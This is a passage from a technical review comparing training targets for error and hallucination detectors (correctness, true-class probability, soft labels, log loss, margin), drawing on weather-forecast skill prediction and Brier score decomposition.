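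Those gains show that the detector helps, but not that the choice of target is the reason. To test this, Corbière and colleagues trained the same detector in other ways. The table combines the 2019 results with later ones for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, from *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020). In CamVid, a set of road scenes, the classifier labels every pixel.

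| Target | Training loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-class probability | Squared error | 50.72 | 49.94 | 50.51 |
| Ratio of true-class to top-class probability | Squared error | – | 48.78 | 51.35 |
| Right or wrong | Cross-entropy | 50.00 | 47.95 | 48.96 |
| Right or wrong | Focal loss | 49.96 | 47.76 | – |
| Right or wrong | Ranking loss | 48.11 | 44.04 | – |

(AUPR in percent. Focal loss is a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy cases. Ranking loss penalizes the detector for scoring a wrong answer above a right one.)

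The true-class probability beat right-or-wrong labels on all three datasets, even though AUPR measures how well a detector finds wrong answers, which should favour those labels. But the comparison also changes the training loss, from cross-entropy to squared error. A cleaner test would fit right-or-wrong labels with squared error too, an option that *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) mentions. The training loss matters, because with right-or-wrong labels on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with the ranking loss lowered the score by 3.9 points, about twice the gap between cross-entropy and the true-class probability. Only one comparison in the table changes the target alone. It is between the true-class probability and the ratio, which is another form of the margin cut off at zero, and each won on one dataset.

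The differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. When Corbière and colleagues repeated the main experiment five times, ConfidNet's score varied by ±1.08 points on SVHN and ±0.55 on CIFAR-10. Its advantage over cross-entropy was 0.72 on SVHN, which could easily be chance, and 1.99 on CIFAR-10. The five-run average on CIFAR-10 was 53.72, almost four points above the figure in the table. The classifier's top probability also scored three points higher than before, so the classifier run seems to have affected the scores more than the training target did.

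Corbière and colleagues think the true-class probability helps because errors are scarce. When a classifier is right on nearly all its training images, nearly all the detector's right-or-wrong labels are the same, but the true-class probability still varies among the right answers. An experiment with held-out images supports the view that scarcity matters. When Corbière and colleagues trained the detector on a held-out tenth of the data, the score for the small digit-reading network fell from 57.3% to 33.4%, below what the network's top probability achieves without a detector. On CIFAR-100 the score hardly changed. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images and 66.0% of the held-out ones, so the training set contained roughly 2,000 errors and the held-out set roughly 1,700. Lahlou and colleagues' advice to fit a loss predictor to examples the main model hasn't seen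 therefore has a drawback when few of those examples are errors.

### Later tests on images

Results after ConfidNet were mixed. *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks* (2020) reused the true-class probability with a different kind of classifier and reports that this combination detected errors best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared ConfidNet and several other methods on six datasets, and none of them consistently beat the classifier's own top probability. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the target, because neither holds the detector fixed while changing the target.

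Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, came closer to a controlled test, using ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used two networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet-50, as both classifiers and detectors. The table gives the AUROC for each pairing, multiplied by 100 so that guessing scores 50.

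| Detector / classifier | Right or wrong, cross-entropy | True-class probability, squared error | Right or wrong, steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT / ViT | 51.62 | 60.14 | 73.68 |
| ViT / ResNet | 51.24 | 66.23 | 74.31 |
| ResNet / ViT | 53.43 | 55.55 | 64.34 |
| ResNet / ResNet | 52.36 | 62.73 | 67.92 |

Training on the true-class probability again beat training on right-or-wrong labels with cross-entropy, this time by 2 to 15 points. Keeping the right-or-wrong labels but replacing cross-entropy with the steep slope loss raised the score by 11 to 23 points. This loss has an upper limit, and the designer sets how steeply it rises separately for right and wrong answers. With the settings for the ViT detector, the penalty is about 20 for fully trusting a wrong answer and about 2.4 for fully distrusting a right one. The loss therefore works partly by giving more weight to the rare errors,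 though it also did better than a standard reweighting method.

A score of 51 or 52 means the detector learned almost nothing. Luo and colleagues attribute this to training data in which the large majority of answers were right, and to images so varied that right and wrong answers were hard to tell apart. Their experiment shows which changes fix failed training, but provides little evidence about which target is best when training works. On CIFAR-10, where training did work, the true-class probability gave a score of 92.12 and the steep slope loss gave 92.22.

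*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tested a detector that predicts log loss and one that predicts correctness on ImageNet, with the same ResNet-50 architecture and five runs each. Most of the 18 methods in the benchmark came within 1.4 points of AUROC of an ordinary classifier with no detector. On nine of the thirteen tasks, the methods ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, so results from small image sets may not generalize.

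### The same score on different scales

In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo asked whether a predictor of some score should always be trained on that score. Their predictors, called assessors, take the features of a case, such as a bank customer's details, and a description of a model's settings, and forecast how well the model will do on that case. They don't see the model's activations or output.

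The experiment covered ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and ten with numerical ones. For each dataset, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained 255 versions of tree-based models and recorded how each did on every test case. They then trained assessors on 70% of those cases and tested them on the rest.

For yes-or-no outcomes, let r be the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. The assessors learned one of three scores:

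- **Logarithmic:** ln r, which is log loss with its sign reversed.
- **Quadratic:** 1 − 2(1 − r)², which is a rescaled Brier score with its sign reversed.
- **Spherical:** r / √(r² + (1 − r)²).

Assessors trained on the logarithmic score often predicted the other scores better than assessors trained directly on those scores. They did so on 8 of the 10 datasets for the quadratic score and 9 of the 10 for the spherical score.

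Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured success by rank correlation, and all three scores rise with r, so they rank any set of cases identically. The three assessors therefore had the same task, ranking cases by r, and differed only in the scale of the number they learned, which makes the experiment an unusually clean test of the effect of scale.

| Score | Change as r falls from 0.90 to 0.80 | Change as r falls from 0.10 to 0.01 | Ratio |
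|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.12 | 2.30 | 20 |
| Quadratic | 0.06 | 0.34 | 6 |
| Spherical | 0.02 | 0.10 | 4 |

The logarithmic scale spreads out confident errors, which were rare in most of the datasets. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it gives those errors more weight. This explanation fits the exception, a physics dataset called Higgs, where the models' probabilities clustered symmetrically around 0.5 and the logarithmic score was a poor substitute for the quadratic one.

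For numerical outcomes, the result was the opposite. Assessors predicted the size of squared errors better when trained on a scale that compresses large errors than when trained on the squared errors themselves. Since stretching the extreme cases helped in one half of the experiment and compressing them helped in the other, neither is a safe general rule for log losses or margins.

The numerical half also weakens the argument that a more informative target must be better. A signed error gives the size and direction of a forecast's error, while an absolute error gives only the size. Yet on all ten datasets, assessors trained on signed error predicted the size less accurately than those trained on absolute error. If a model is 5 too high on one case and 5 too low on a similar one, the average signed error is 0, even though both forecasts were off by 5. Average margins can mislead in the same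 way, as Group B's did earlier.

These results don't settle what an internal hallucination detector should be trained to predict. None of the assessors was trained on right-or-wrong labels, and none used a model's activations as input. With only two possible answers, the margin also rises with r, so the experiment can't show what happens when log loss and the margin rank questions differently.

### Hard and soft labels on language models

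The closest experiment on language models comes from Miftakhova and Zaytsev, who compared hard labels with soft labels, which give the share of ten sampled answers that are wrong. Their detector uses the model's activations on the prompt, before the model answers. It takes a learned weighted average of the activations across tokens and applies a logistic regression to the result. They trained it with cross-entropy loss for both kinds of label.

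Five models answered questions from SQuAD, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Wikipedia passages as context. Each detector was trained on 6,000 to 8,500 questions. The table gives AUROC × 100, with the hard-label result before each arrow and the soft-label result after it.

| Model | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.39 → 69.24 | 62.79 → 66.30 | 54.41 → 62.53 |
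| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.95 → 80.15 | 68.98 → 71.18 | 58.10 → 58.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.19 → 85.66 | 78.97 → 81.52 | 74.84 → 74.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.93 → 77.01 | 72.94 → 74.13 | 60.13 → 65.48 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 73.23 → 78.00 | 70.22 → 71.56 | 63.29 → 63.29 |

Detectors trained on soft labels did better than those trained on hard labels in 13 of the 15 comparisons and tied in the other two. The average gain was 3.1 points on SQuAD, 2.2 on Natural Questions and 2.8 on HotpotQA. The test used right-or-wrong labels, which should have favoured the detectors trained on hard labels, so the result is good evidence that soft labels are easier to learn from at this scale. It doesn't show how well either kind of detector predicts the error rate of sampled answers, which is what soft labels are meant to capture.

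The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual gains. If 30% of the answers in a test set of 1,500 questions are wrong, an AUROC of 75 has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing two detectors on the same questions is more precise, but a gain of half a point is still weak evidence of a real difference. The exact ties on HotpotQA are also odd, since two detectors trained on different labels would rarely score the same to two decimal places.

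On HotpotQA, increasing the number of samples per question from three to ten also raised the AUROC, from 57.47 to 59.07 for Llama-2-7B and from 52.47 to 58.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the main results give Llama-2-7B 65.48 with ten samples, about six points higher than in this check. That gap is larger than most of the gains from soft labels, so the setup or random variation between runs may matter as much as the label.

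When the detector also read the answer, soft labels no longer helped consistently. This fits the earlier point that a soft label describes the question rather than a particular answer.

### Other continuous labels

Miftakhova and Zaytsev also compared the share of wrong answers with five other continuous labels built from the same questions.

| Soft label | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
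| Share of sampled answers that are wrong | 79.45 | 74.13 |
| The same share, weighted by each answer's probability | 77.77 | 74.02 |
| Log-probability gap between wrong and right answers | 66.16 | 73.75 |
| Difference in meaning between the greedy and reference answers | 62.03 | 55.93 |
| Average difference in meaning over the samples | 54.68 | 58.24 |
| The same average, weighted by each answer's probability | 59.31 | 58.90 |

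(AUROC × 100, described as an average over models.)

Labels based on meaning did badly, probably because closeness in meaning is a poor guide to correctness. For example, "Sydney" is close in meaning to "Canberra" but is not the capital of Australia.

The log-probability gap is the nearest thing to a margin in any of these experiments. Miftakhova and Zaytsev took the average log-probability per token of the wrong samples, subtracted that of the right samples, and squeezed the difference into the range from 0 to 1:

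s = σ(average for wrong answers − average for right answers)

On SQuAD it scored 13 points lower than the share of wrong answers, but on Natural Questions the two scored nearly the same. The poor result on SQuAD is weak evidence against the margin, because the label differs from a margin in important ways. It compares averages, so it gives no special weight to the strongest wrong answer. And when all ten samples are right or all ten are wrong, one of the two averages doesn't exist, so Miftakhova and Zaytsev replaced it with the reference answer's log-probability per token, shifted by a tenth of its size.

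Suppose a model answers one question correctly five times out of ten, and the average log-probability is −0.2 for the right answers and −1.5 for the wrong ones. The label is then σ(−1.3) = 0.21. On a second question, all ten answers are right, and the average log-probability is −0.2 for both these answers and the reference answer. The stand-in for the missing wrong answers is within 0.02 of −0.2, so the label is about 0.5. The detector is therefore trained to rate a question the model always gets right as riskier than one it gets wrong half the time. Results on SQuAD may have suffered more just because it had more questions of the second kind.

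It is also unclear which models the comparison covers. For the share of wrong answers, it gives 79.45 on SQuAD and 74.13 on Natural Questions, but the averages in the main results are 78.0 and 72.9. The 74.13 figure is identical to the result for Llama-2-7B alone.

### The reversal on multiple-choice questions

Soft labels did much worse than hard ones on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 56.95 with soft labels and 74.40 with hard ones. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that soft labels don't help when the answer is a single token.

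One possible reason is the mismatch between greedy and sampled answers described earlier, which can be large with ten answer options. When the greedy answer is right but sampled answers are often wrong, a test on greedy errors penalizes a detector for correctly predicting the high error rate of sampled answers.

A gap of 17 points seems too large for this to explain fully. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the detector trained on hard labels scored exactly 50.00, meaning it failed to rank the questions at all, and the soft-label version scored 53.55. A plain linear detector with hard labels reached 63.89 on the same model. The more complex detector was evidently hard to train on this dataset, and the evidence for the reversal comes from the one model for which it worked. Sampling was also unnecessary, because with a fixed list of options, one run of the model gives the exact probability that a sampled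 answer is wrong, 1 − p(c). A repeat of the experiment could therefore use soft labels with no sampling noise.

### The missing three-way comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same activation detector separately on correctness, log loss and the margin. Most current detectors, such as those in *Grounding Probes* and the work of Mrykhin and Malykh, learn only from right-or-wrong labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares probes with different targets on the same models, but the probes are meant to find where a chain of reasoning goes wrong, and their targets do not include log loss or the margin. The comparison may also be unfair, because about two thirds of the evaluations used reasoning traces that one probe had trained on, and there is no record of how the problems were split for another.

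Multiple-choice questions would be the best place to start, because one run of the language model gives all three targets exactly, without sampling or disputes over how an answer is worded. The questions need more than two options, because with only two, log loss and the margin are the same quantity on different scales.

Every detector should have the same architecture, take the same activations as input and use the same training and test questions. The experiments should pair each target with each training loss. Fitting all three targets with squared error, after rescaling them to the same spread, would remove the ambiguity in the ConfidNet results. A second round, with the most suitable loss for each target, would show what a careful designer could achieve. Intermediate targets such as p(c), the clipped log loss and the squeezed margin are easy to add, and would show whether any advantage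 comes from the quantity itself or only from its scale.

The experimenters should also run each detector with and without the model's own probabilities as extra inputs. A forecast of log loss or margin is easier to interpret alongside those probabilities, as the two-option formulas showed, and a detector without them may do badly for that reason alone. The comparison should include the self-estimate of loss and the top-two gap as baselines, since neither needs training.

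To deal with the bias in the test, experimenters should run every detector on every test: ranking greedy errors, ranking errors in sampled answers, and predicting the actual log loss and margin. The results would form a grid with targets as rows and tests as columns. On each test, the detector trained on the matching target should do best, so a win by any other detector would be the interesting result. Before comparing probabilities, the experimenters should recalibrate all the detectors on the same held-out questions, since only the correctness detector already outputs a probability of correctness.

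Repeating the experiment with training sets of, say, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 questions would test whether continuous targets win because they make better use of scarce data. If so, detectors trained on log loss or the margin should predict greedy errors better than one trained on correctness when the training set is small, and the gap should close as it grows. If the gap persists, the cause may be that a linear detector can't represent the ideal ranking. Training a more flexible detector would test this.

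The test set has to be large, because the reported differences are often only two or three points. Suppose two detectors each have an AUROC of 75, 30% of the answers are wrong, and the detectors' AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8. With 1,500 test questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the test would usually miss a true gap of one point. With 20,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.25 points. The experiment would still need several language models and several training runs, since the ConfidNet results differed by almost four points between two sets of runs. It would require modest compute, because the language model has to process each question only once and training the detectors adds little.

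## How weather services predict the errors of their own forecasts

Meteorologists faced a similar choice of target in the 1980s. Their computer forecasts were improving on average but still varied widely in quality from day to day. A forecaster who knew that today's three-day forecast was less reliable than usual could word it more cautiously. In March 1986, Tennekes, Baede and Opsteegh presented *Forecasting forecast skill* at a European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) workshop. Their slogan, "No forecast is complete without a forecast of forecast skill!", became popular, and weather services now have decades of experience predicting forecast errors and checking those predictions.

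### Which error to predict

The most familiar measure of forecast error is root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and observation across the points on a map. Palmer and Tibaldi (1988), in *On the Prediction of Forecast Skill*, fitted their equations to six winters of ten-day forecasts and tested them on a seventh. They predicted RMS error directly and derived a measure of pattern from it. The equations captured some of the slow changes in skill but missed much of the day-to-day variation.

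The US National Meteorological Center (NMC) chose the pattern measure, called anomaly correlation, for a system it began running in 1990. An anomaly is a departure from what is normal for the place and season. Anomaly correlation compares the map of forecast anomalies with the map of observed ones. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists generally consider a forecast useful down to about 0.6.

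Wobus and Kalnay (1993), in *Two Years of Operational Prediction of Forecast Skill at NMC*, defend this choice with the great blizzard of March 1993. The 5.5-day forecasts for North America and Japan had similar RMS errors, but the blizzard's anomaly was so large that only the North American forecast got the general flow right. The forecasts were of the height at which air pressure falls to a set level. If the typical error is 50 metres in both regions and is unrelated to the weather pattern, an anomaly of 200 metres gives a correlation of 200/√(200² + 50²) = 0.97, and an anomaly of 60 metres gives 0.77. As with Q1 and Q2, the better measure depends on the user. RMS error suits someone who needs the height to within 50 metres, while correlation suits someone who needs to know whether a storm is coming.

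A third option is a yes-or-no label. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) counts a forecast as a "bust" if its anomaly correlation is below 40% on day six. Like a right-or-wrong label, this label separates 39% from 41% but treats 39% and 0% alike. Two of the systems it compared had about the same number of busts, but not always on the same dates, so one system's busts would be unreliable labels for the other.

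### Ensembles and their spread

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period that start from slightly different conditions. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences can grow into large ones. Depending on the day they start, the forecasts may stay close for a week or soon diverge. The spread is their standard deviation. A large spread should mean a large error, because the instability that drives the forecasts apart also drives them away from the real weather. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to sample several answers and measure how much they differ, as semantic entropy does.

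Kalnay and Dalcher (1987) started forecasts from five different estimates of the current weather and measured how well the results agreed by their average correlation. Agreement predicted forecast quality very well within single regions but poorly for the Northern Hemisphere as a whole, where forecasts are usually excellent in some regions and poor in others. A single risk score for a long answer with dozens of facts has the same weakness, because the answer can mix correct and incorrect facts.

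The NMC system got its ensemble almost free by comparing its own forecast with those of the British, Japanese and European centres and with an average of its own two latest runs. Every day it fitted a new regression to the previous 60 days. A typical equation, for North America 3.5 days ahead, was

predicted anomaly correlation = 0.66 × agreement + 0.12 × anomaly size + 0.06 × persistence + 0.08

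Anomaly size is measured in hundreds of metres, and persistence is how closely the forecast resembles the current weather. Agreement averaged 0.83 that spring, and a fall to 0.63 lowers the predicted score by 0.13.

For most mid-latitude regions, the correlation between predicted and observed skill was 0.4 to 0.7 for forecasts three to four days ahead. Wobus and Kalnay judged 0.4 high enough to follow slow changes in skill and 0.6 high enough to follow daily ones. A 1991 simulation by Barker did no better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 over the first ten days, even though it used about a hundred runs and a model that was perfect by construction.

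### Why the correlation has a ceiling

Even a perfect ensemble predicts only how large the error is likely to be. Suppose the spread on a given day is σ and the error is

e = σz

where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and is independent of σ. The ensemble is perfect here because σ is exactly the standard deviation of the possible errors. The size of the error is σ|z|, and the average of |z| is

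a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

Let μ be the average spread over many days and s its standard deviation. Because z is independent of σ, the covariance of spread and error size is

E[σ²|z|] − E[σ]E[σ|z|] = a(E[σ²] − μ²) = as²

The average of z² is 1, so the variance of the error size is

E[σ²] − a²μ² = s² + (1 − a²)μ²

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

ρ = as / √(s² + (1 − a²)μ²)

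The second term under the root is positive, so ρ is below a, which is about 0.80. It approaches that limit only when the spread varies greatly from day to day, and it is zero when the spread never changes.

The ceiling is much lower in practice. Grimit and Mass, in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, measure the variation in spread by the standard deviation of its logarithm, which is typically 0.3 to 0.5 in real ensembles. If spread follows the log-normal distribution they assume, s is 31% to 53% of μ, and a perfect ensemble would have a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.53. Barker's range was almost the same, though that may be partly a coincidence, because Barker used errors averaged over a hemisphere. The ceiling of 0.80 applies to single errors, and averaging removes some of their randomness. When Wobus and Kalnay averaged predicted and observed skill over five days, for example, the correlation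 typically rose by 0.1 to 0.2.

In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) concluded from such statistics that spread and skill should correlate more strongly where spread varies more from day to day, and that spread should be most useful as a predictor when it is unusually large or small. In operational US forecasts, they found that the strength of the relationship did vary from place to place with the variability of spread.

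### What the ceiling means for detectors

A hallucination detector can have a low correlation with its target for the same reason. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 10% chance of being wrong and the other half have a 30% chance, and a detector gives every answer its exact risk. If p is that risk and y is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the covariance of p and y is the variance of p, so

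correlation = (standard deviation of p) / (standard deviation of y) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

The detector explains only 6% of the variance in outcomes, yet no detector with the same information could do better.

Wobus and Kalnay point out that predicting skill perfectly would require many possible outcomes to compare with the forecast, while the atmosphere provides only one. A language model, however, can answer the same question repeatedly. Grading ten answers per question makes the test less noisy without changing the detector. If the 10% and 30% in the example are error rates under sampling, this raises the ceiling on the correlation between the detector's forecasts and the share of wrong answers from 0.25 to 0.63.

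Greedy correctness, log loss and the margin are fixed once the model, question and reference answer are fixed, so taking more samples doesn't improve how accurately a detector can predict them. They look random to the detector only because its inputs leave out relevant information. More informative activations would allow better predictions.

An evaluator can use simulation to estimate what a detector's correlation should be. The evaluator treats each forecast as the true risk, draws a random outcome from it, and computes the correlation between the forecasts and the simulated outcomes. If the real correlation is much lower than the simulated one, the detector is probably miscalibrated. If the two are similar but low, the detector's scores may not vary much, and it may need better inputs. For log loss or margin, the simulation needs a full distribution of possible values, because an average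 doesn't show how far outcomes scatter around it.

Some bad results have causes other than the ceiling. The linear probes that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained to predict KL divergence did worse than a constant forecast in three of four model families. The probes' target already averaged over the possible next tokens, so the failure can't be due to the luck of a single draw.

### Checking errors in groups

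A single error is weak evidence about the quality of an error forecast, so many similar forecasts need to be checked together. Roulston (2005) tested this in *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts*, using ECMWF forecasts for 2,911 points over North America. For pressure-surface heights four days ahead, the correlation between spread and absolute error was only 0.43. Roulston then sorted the forecasts by spread, split them into blocks of 1,000 and plotted each block's average error against its average spread. The points fell close to a straight line, so spread was a good guide to average error even though it could not predict individual errors well.

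If errors are normally distributed, even a perfect ensemble produces a line with a slope of about 0.80, not 1, because the average absolute error is 0.80 times the standard deviation. Sorting also introduces a bias, because a finite ensemble sometimes underestimates the true spread by chance, and those cases collect in the lowest blocks, while overestimates collect in the highest. Detector scores are noisy too, so the true values behind extreme scores tend to be less extreme. Recalibration on held-out questions corrects for this on average.

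Roulston also tested two predictors that need no ensemble. The average error at the same place over the past 30 days correlated at 0.27 with the new forecast's error, and the steepness of the forecast map at that point correlated at 0.25. A hallucination detector should likewise have to beat simple baselines, such as the model's past error rate on the same subject.

### From one number to a full distribution

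Grouping forecasts by a single number discards information, and which number discards the least depends on the user. Grimit and Mass simulated 10,000 forecasts from perfect 50-run ensembles and tried to predict both the size of the error and whether the forecast was a success. They divided the possible outcomes into ten equally likely bins and counted a forecast as a success if the observation fell in the bin the ensemble had predicted.

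| Information used | Skill for size of error | Skill for success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble distribution | 0.060 | 0.164 |
| Variance of the runs | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Entropy across the bins | 0.017 | 0.095 |
| Share of runs in the fullest bin | 0.012 | 0.103 |

(0 means no better than a forecast based on all past errors, and 1 means perfect.)

Variance was the best single number for predicting the size of the error but the worst for predicting success. The full distribution was best at both tasks because both can be predicted from it. The variance result supports matching the forecast to the decision, although the experiment varied the information used for prediction, not a training target.

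*Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) builds an error predictor on this principle. The network takes an official US forecast of a storm's position and predicts a two-dimensional bell curve for the size and direction of the forecast's error. Its inputs include the storm's strength and the disagreement among four weather models. The training loss is minus the log of the probability that the curve gave to the actual error, so it penalizes a narrow curve when the error is large and a wide one when the error is small.

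Fernandez and colleagues tested the network on each of 11 seasons after training it on the other ten. When they sorted forecasts into thirds by the width of the predicted curve, the groups with wider curves had larger errors. The region meant to contain the storm 66% of the time contained it at close to that rate. Calibration wasn't perfect, because too many storms fell very near the centre of the curve or far out in its tails. The network still did better than the official "cone of uncertainty", whose width stays fixed for a whole season, and about as well as a US ensemble that takes far more computation to run.

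Adding up the part of the curve that lies over land gives the probability of landfall, even though the network never trained on whether a storm would reach land. A detector could likewise predict a mean and a standard deviation for the margin, and the part of that curve above zero would give the probability of a correct answer. This would separate the two groups of questions described earlier that have the same mean margin but different error rates. The accuracy of these probabilities depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so they would need checking against grades.

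Other networks predict the signed error. *Predicting Forecast Error for the HRRR Using LSTM Neural Networks* (Evans, Sulia and colleagues, 2025) did this for a US short-range model at 244 weather stations, training on 2018 to 2022 and testing on 2024. Using the predicted errors to correct the forecasts improved them by an average of 48% for precipitation, 25% for temperature and 15% for wind. The network often correctly predicted that more rain would fall than forecast but underestimated how much more, which is the more dangerous mistake where floods are a risk. A predicted margin can't correct an answer in this way when there are more than two options, because knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't reveal which other answer is right.

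Some error predictors take only the starting weather as input, much as a hallucination detector can take the prompt alone. Scher and Messori (2018) trained a network to give each starting state a single confidence value. The network was less skilful than an ensemble but needed very little compute, and its main limit seemed to be the number of past forecasts available for training.

### How meteorologists check AI weather ensembles

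Many AI weather models produce a single forecast with no estimate of its error. Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, turned four such models into ensembles by making small random changes to their weights. The results came fairly close to those of models trained to produce ensembles, but the best place to make the changes differed from model to model.

Models trained to produce ensembles often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as their training loss. It is a proper scoring rule for forecasts of a quantity, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. The choice of training loss affects calibration. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) found that an ensemble trained with CRPS had a much more realistic spread than one that learned to remove noise from weather maps. The noise-removing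 ensemble was often overconfident.

A standard check is the spread-skill ratio, which *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) defines for an ensemble of M runs as

√((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMS error of the ensemble average

A well-calibrated ensemble scores about 1. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports averages of 0.92 to 0.97 over days 1 to 10, depending on the variable. It also uses rank histograms, which count how often the observation falls in each position relative to the runs, such as below all of them or between the lowest two. In a calibrated ensemble these positions should be equally common, so with an ensemble of that size the observation should fall outside the range of the runs in 4% of cases. On day 10 it did so in 4.6% to 5.2% of cases.

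Such averages can hide serious faults. Suppose half of all days are easy, with a true error standard deviation of 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3, but an ensemble always has a spread of 2.24. Its spread-skill ratio is 1, because the overall RMS error is also 2.24. Its 90% ranges contain the outcome on 89% of days overall, but on almost all easy days and only 78% of hard ones. *Verifying relationship between ensemble forecast spread and skill* therefore recommends making a separate rank histogram for each level of spread. In this example the spread never changes, so exposing the problem would require grouping the days by some other feature, such as season or region.

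*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) found faults of this kind in three leading models, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, whose ranges for temperature and precipitation were generally too narrow, especially in extreme weather. Asch and colleagues corrected the ranges with a simple rule. The 90% range widens by 0.9 of a small step after each miss, when the actual value falls outside it, and narrows by 0.1 of a step after each hit, so the adjustments balance when one forecast in ten misses. Within days, average coverage was within one percentage point of the target. However, the method guarantees only long-run average coverage, and coverage of extremes improved but stayed too low in places.

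### Where the analogy fails

This correction works because every forecast can later be compared with the actual weather. Asch and colleagues knew whether a five-day forecast had missed once the five days were up. The NMC system could refit its equations every day and adapt when a forecasting centre changed its model. But many language model answers are never checked, and those that are checked are rarely a random sample, since people tend to check answers that a detector has flagged or a user has complained about.

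Suppose a detector flags 100 of 1,000 answers and reviewers find that 40 of them are wrong. The reviewers still don't know how many of the other 900 are wrong. If they also grade a random 200 of the unflagged answers and find six errors, they can estimate that about 27 errors went unflagged, although the true error rate among unflagged answers could plausibly be from 1% to 6%. A weather service gets the equivalent information from its routine observations.

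Weather services also measure errors on a scale that doesn't depend on the forecasting model, so an error of two degrees means the same thing before and after an upgrade. Log loss and margin use the language model's own probabilities, so an update that makes the model more confident can change both, even on questions where its greedy answer stays the same. Grades of right and wrong depend less on the model, provided the grading standard stays fixed. An operator who wants to monitor a detector the way meteorologists monitor their forecasts will therefore need some graded answers, whichever target the detector was trained on.

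## How the target affects calibration and resolution

Graded answers let an operator measure calibration and resolution separately. An operator can usually correct poor calibration after training but can do little about poor resolution, so resolution should matter more than calibration in the choice of target.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

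Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for poor calibration, so 0 is the best value. Suppose a detector gives only a few distinct forecasts of error. Let f be one of them, w the share of answers that receive it, e the error rate among those answers, and ē the overall error rate. Then

- reliability = Σ w(f − e)²
- resolution = Σ w(e − ē)²
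- uncertainty = ē(1 − ē)

where the sums run over the distinct forecasts. The table works this out for an invented detector and 1,000 answers.

| Forecast chance of error | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 0.0018 | 0.0128 |
| 40% | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.0120 | 0 |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0.0080 | 0.0320 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.0218 | 0.0448 |

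Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.0218 − 0.0448 + 0.16 = 0.137. The detector overstates the risk in every group. The middle group adds nothing to resolution because its error rate equals the overall rate.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same numbers. Recalibrating the forecasts, by replacing each one with the error rate observed for it (4%, 20% and 60%), lowers the Brier score from 0.137 to 0.1152. A constant forecast of 20% for every answer scores 0.16. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score, 0.137 − 0.1152, and resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the constant one, 0.16 − 0.1152.

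The constant forecast can be too easy to beat. When Siegert evaluated forecasts of European summer temperatures, changing the baseline from the long-run climate to a forecast based on the previous summer reduced resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees. A detector that reads questions on several subjects has the same problem, because some of its resolution may come from the model being worse at chemistry than at geography, which a table of past error rates would also show.

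### The log score and real-valued targets

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the split to every strictly proper score for a finite set of outcomes. For the logarithmic score, the KL divergence replaces the squared differences:

log score = Σ w·KL(e, f) − Σ w·KL(e, ē) + H(ē)

where KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and H is the entropy defined earlier. For the detector in the table, this gives 0.0610 − 0.1317 + 0.5004 = 0.4297. This score measures the detector's forecasts, not the language model's.

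The Brier and log scores can rank the calibration of the same forecasts differently. Suppose the detector had forecast a 0.01% risk of error, instead of 10%, for its safest group, where 4% of answers are wrong. That group's Brier penalty would fall from 0.0018 to 0.0008, because 4% is closer to 0.01% than to 10%, but its log penalty would rise from 0.013 to 0.100. An operator who worries most about wrong answers being labeled safe should therefore check the log score too.

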